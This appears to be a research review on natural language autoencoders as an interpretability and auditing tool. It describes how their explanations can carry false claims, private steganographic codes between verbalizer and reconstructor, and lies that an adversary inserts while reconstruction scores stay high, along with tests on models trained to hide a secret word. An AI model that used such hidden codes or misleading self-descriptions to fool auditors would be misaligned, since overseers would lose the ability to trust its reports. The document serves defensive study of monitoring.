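A description can be false and still informative. In one example, the source text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, but it offers three invented ones, including "Tracy Ellzell". This has the same ending as the correct name, and a reconstructor might be able to use the resemblance.

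The loss rewards any words that bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original. If debt in the loan file is 62% of income, the false statement "debt is 60% of income" may produce a better reconstruction than the true but vague "debt is high". Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction tests sufficiency, not faithfulness, because an explanation can identify an activation without describing it correctly.

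These error rates cover only claims that researchers can compare with the text. A claim that the text doesn't support might still be true of the model, for example if the model wrongly expects a certain word to come next. Auditors care most about claims describing what the model believes or plans, and nobody can check those against the text.

### Starting from false statements

Because the warm start depends on Claude's guesses, researchers tested what happens when the guesses are wrong. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary summaries and one with summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. After the warm start, the FVE was 0.61 for the ordinary NLA and 0.33 for the other. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 0.70 and 0.68, almost closing the gap.

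The claims did not converge in the same way. A judge model rated how many were plausible, which here meant true of the text or of the world. Reinforcement learning lowered the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%, and raised the share from 0.08% to 0.7% for the NLA started on false statements.

Claude's false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly in nearly every case, which may have been enough for most of the reconstruction. When the researchers kept only the paragraph of each ordinary summary that described the last word, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score may therefore come from describing a single word and its immediate surroundings, in which case the reward has little influence on what the rest of the explanation claims.

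In another experiment, the reward did remove content that the verbalizer had learned from the summaries. The researchers ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 of about 780 training steps. When Claude instead wrote admiration for Carthage into the summaries as metaphors, the share of explanations mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

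The sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation, so it used up some of the limited tokens without giving the reconstructor any information. A false detail that varies with the activation can be informative, so training on this reward may not remove it.

These experiments used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate claims but reconstructs less well than either of these (its FVE is 0.61).

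### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on an explanation's individual claims. The method is to change one claim to a false alternative, leave the rest alone and see how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The score is

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the cosine measures how closely the rebuilt activation points in the direction of the original, and the floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. A claim counts as *grounded* if changing it lowers r by more than a threshold. For example, a drop from 0.84 to 0.80 counts at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

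The NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B had an average r of 0.84 on web text. Of the 1,517 specific claims Dingeto tested, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at the lowest threshold and 1.6% at the highest. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected the reconstruction, but hiding the explanation's content words ruined the reconstruction, which therefore seems to depend much more on the general topic than on the specific facts.

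The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many real cases. In a control where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. The specific facts may also be largely missing from the activation, in which case the verbalizer is adding details that aren't there. Dingeto trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations directly, and the probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic.

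Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so that the true content would be known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer gave a false value for some fact and the reconstructor depended on that value to rebuild the activation. In the marketplace scenes, one code used a fact that appeared in the text only after the point where the activation was taken. The activation could not have contained that fact, so the verbalizer's sentence could only be a signal to the reconstructor.

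A false statement in fluent English doesn't look like a code the way a selected comma does. Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations. For facts that carried codes, the share of claims the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The share held up for true claims, so the independent reconstructor was not just worse in general. If the new reconstructor had been trained on the verbalizer's output, it could have learned the code, as new predictors can in word selection.

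### Why swapped meanings leave the score unchanged

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, so that R(V(h)) is the rebuilt version of the activation h. Let σ be any exactly reversible rule that replaces each possible text with another, such as swapping the words "above" and "below" wherever they occur.

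Now build a new pair. The new verbalizer writes what the old one would have written and then applies σ. The new reconstructor first undoes σ and then reads the text as the old one did. The rebuilt activation is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The two swaps cancel, so the new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as before, and any score calculated from the rebuilt activations is unchanged. But where the old verbalizer wrote "Debt is above the limit", the new one writes "Debt is below the limit", and a loan officer reading it draws the wrong conclusion. If σ is a random rearrangement of all texts, a human reader learns nothing from the explanations, even though the reconstruction is just as accurate.

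Denamganaï also proves that a reader who takes the new explanations at face value does exactly as well as one who confuses "above" and "below" when reading the old explanations. An explanation's usefulness to a reader therefore depends on whether the reader and the verbalizer use words the same way, which the reconstruction score can't measure.

The proof doesn't show that training will produce swapped meanings. The warm start and the Kullback–Leibler penalty, neither of which is part of the reconstruction score, both favor the usage the verbalizer learned first. But they are only as good as the summaries. In the experiment with false statements, a penalty for drifting from the starting point would have helped preserve those statements.

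The proof also requires the reconstructor to change along with the verbalizer. With a fixed reconstructor, swapping "above" and "below" would usually make the reconstruction worse. This is why Dingeto's independent reconstructor could detect codes that the original one couldn't.

### The right conversation but the wrong account

Even without private codes, an explanation could score high on reconstruction and still be of little help to an auditor. Training only requires the verbalizer to describe one activation well enough to rebuild it, not to help anyone tell a true account of what the model is processing from a similar false one. Denamganaï therefore tested two abilities separately. *Identification* is recognizing which conversation an explanation comes from. *Discrimination* is telling a true account of that conversation from a close but false one.

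The main experiment used 96 real conversations between users and chatbots. For each one, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. Several readers ranked the accounts, and each reader's score was the share of false versions ranked below the true one.

Some rivals can be recognized without evidence, for example by their odd wording. To correct for this, Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation, used the result as a baseline, and reported the normalized gain over it.

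A model judge that read the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The table compares this judge with three other readers. The identification column gives the plain score, where chance is about 0.5. The last two columns give the gain with the true account in its original wording and the gain with a paraphrase of it.

| Reader and evidence | Identification score | Discrimination gain | Gain with paraphrase |
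|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, full transcript | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Model judge, explanation | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor, explanation | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor from Gemma's NLA, explanation | 0.806 | 18.1% | 7.3% |

The readers that used Qwen's explanations or activations mostly gained 58% to 74% at identification but did far worse at discrimination. The reconstructors' gains of about 18% were no longer significant once the true account was paraphrased, so they had probably responded to its wording rather than its claims. The model judge's gain persisted after paraphrasing but was small, at about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google.

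Private codes don't explain these results for Qwen, because a reconstructor from another NLA did at least as well as Qwen's own. Gemma's own reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 points on the original wording, which suggests some private conventions, but Qwen's did better on the paraphrases. Both NLAs discriminated poorly either way.

The score from the transcript is near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the same transcript. The activation may also lack many of the details that separate the accounts, since a linear probe that read it directly had gains of only 17% and 5%. The verbalizer may therefore not be the cause of the low scores, but an auditor who relies on its explanations has the same problem either way.

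Chalnev had seen a similar split. By Denamganaï's account, Chalnev's explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying what the activations contained. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mostly as a sign that the training loop was working, rather than that the explanations were good.

Denamganaï's second experiment concerns whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In half of the cases the model had switched to the hinted option, and in the other half the hint pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so an auditor can't tell from the transcript whether the hint caused the answer, whereas they could check what a conversation was about from the transcript without an explanation.

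The activation just before the answer contained relevant information, since a linear probe could tell the two cases apart with a score of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. After Denamganaï removed a shortcut that depended on knowing the right answers, no reader of the explanations had a gain above 8%. The explanations covered only one token per prompt, so a description of an earlier token might have mentioned the hint. Still, the result agrees with the prompt-editing tests by Karvonen and colleagues, where NLAs were among the tools that didn't help.

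### Evidence of more than a summary

According to Denamganaï, the researcher Anurin found that the released NLAs largely summarize the preceding text. An auditor could read the text instead of a summary, but several studies from late 2026 suggest that the explanations can offer more than that.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. The model received either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the explanations than with the text for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

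Explaining the activations adds no information about the writer but makes the existing information easier to use, so the benefit depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less room for an explanation to improve its accuracy.

Models trained to keep a secret provide a clearer test. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used three versions of each of four open models, trained to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying it. They gave all three versions the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The explanations named a version's own secret at 12% to 25% of the tokens in the prompt and another version's secret at no more than 2.8%. A summary of the text would have been the same for all three, so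 the secret must have come from the activations. The NLAs worked on these modified models even though they had been trained only on the originals.

One practical drawback of the method is that explaining every token of a long transcript is very slow. In the same study, explaining just 5% of the tokens, chosen by their place in the structure of the chat, kept about 96% of the success rate of explaining them all on three of four datasets.

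Explanations also reflect arithmetic on activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations following the word analogy king − man + woman = queen. Explanations of the combined activation named the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. Association with one of the added words can't fully account for this. In cases where explanations of the activation for the equivalent of "woman" never named the target, explanations of the combined activation still did so 77% to 82% of the time.

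Editing explanations can also help shorten a model's reasoning. Reasoning models often stop to recheck work that was already right. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) took 35 places in one solution where a small model was about to start such a check. The last paragraph of each explanation predicted what the model would write next, and Vitenko replaced it with a prediction that the model would carry on without checking. Vitenko then averaged the differences between the edited and original reconstructions into a single vector and added it to the model's activations at paragraph breaks in other problems. On grade-school math, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 points of accuracy.

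On competition problems, the vector lowered scores by 3 to 7 points because it suppressed useful checks along with the others. This NLA was also poor at reconstructing activations taken from reasoning, with an FVE of 0.30, and one of its explanations quoted a sentence the model had never written. Evidently, an inaccurate explanation can still be useful for steering. Vitenko did not test whether the explanation was needed, and running two handwritten sentences through the reconstructor might have worked just as well.

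### Changing what training rewards

Better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tracked nine measures of usefulness over 500 training steps. All nine improved during the first 100 steps, but two then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One was how accurately the explanations revealed a book's historical period, and the other was how often they named a plausible method for a math problem that the model had solved without writing out its reasoning. Information that matters to an auditor may contribute little to rebuilding the activation, and further training can replace it with information that contributes more.

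Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA gives the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, but the reconstructor still reconstructs only one layer's activations. For the last 50 training steps, a judge model also rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones. The explanations' claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on other measures. When they applied the judge's reward throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. The improved NLA's explanations were no better at revealing whether a hint had misled the model.

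Lek and colleagues instead change the reconstruction task, because squared error ignores some kinds of information. If many activations H fit an explanation e, and μ is their average, the lowest expected error a guess of length 1 can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average is zero, so the lowest error is 2. The correct explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the explanation gets no reward. Measured by mutual information, it would score log 2, or 0.69.

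Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the explanation "horizontal" identifies the original as right, so it now earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller increase in false claims than standard training and fewer writing defects. The reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a false but informative detail can score well.

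Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but the verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences. RECAP, the approach that worked, instead trains the model under study. During training, small linear predictors must recover chosen facts from the model's activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the template stories and marketplace scenes, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. The model's loss at predicting text rose by only 0.001.

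The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. A linear probe could read the chosen facts reliably, but a new verbalizer stated only 44% to 46% of them correctly. The probe was more useful for checking the verbalizer's claims. When an adversary edited explanations to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still separated lies from true claims with a score of 0.95. The score for a model trained without RECAP was 0.51, about chance. This check covers only facts the developers chose in advance, whereas the NLA in the language-switching case was useful because it pointed to something the auditors hadn't thought to look for.
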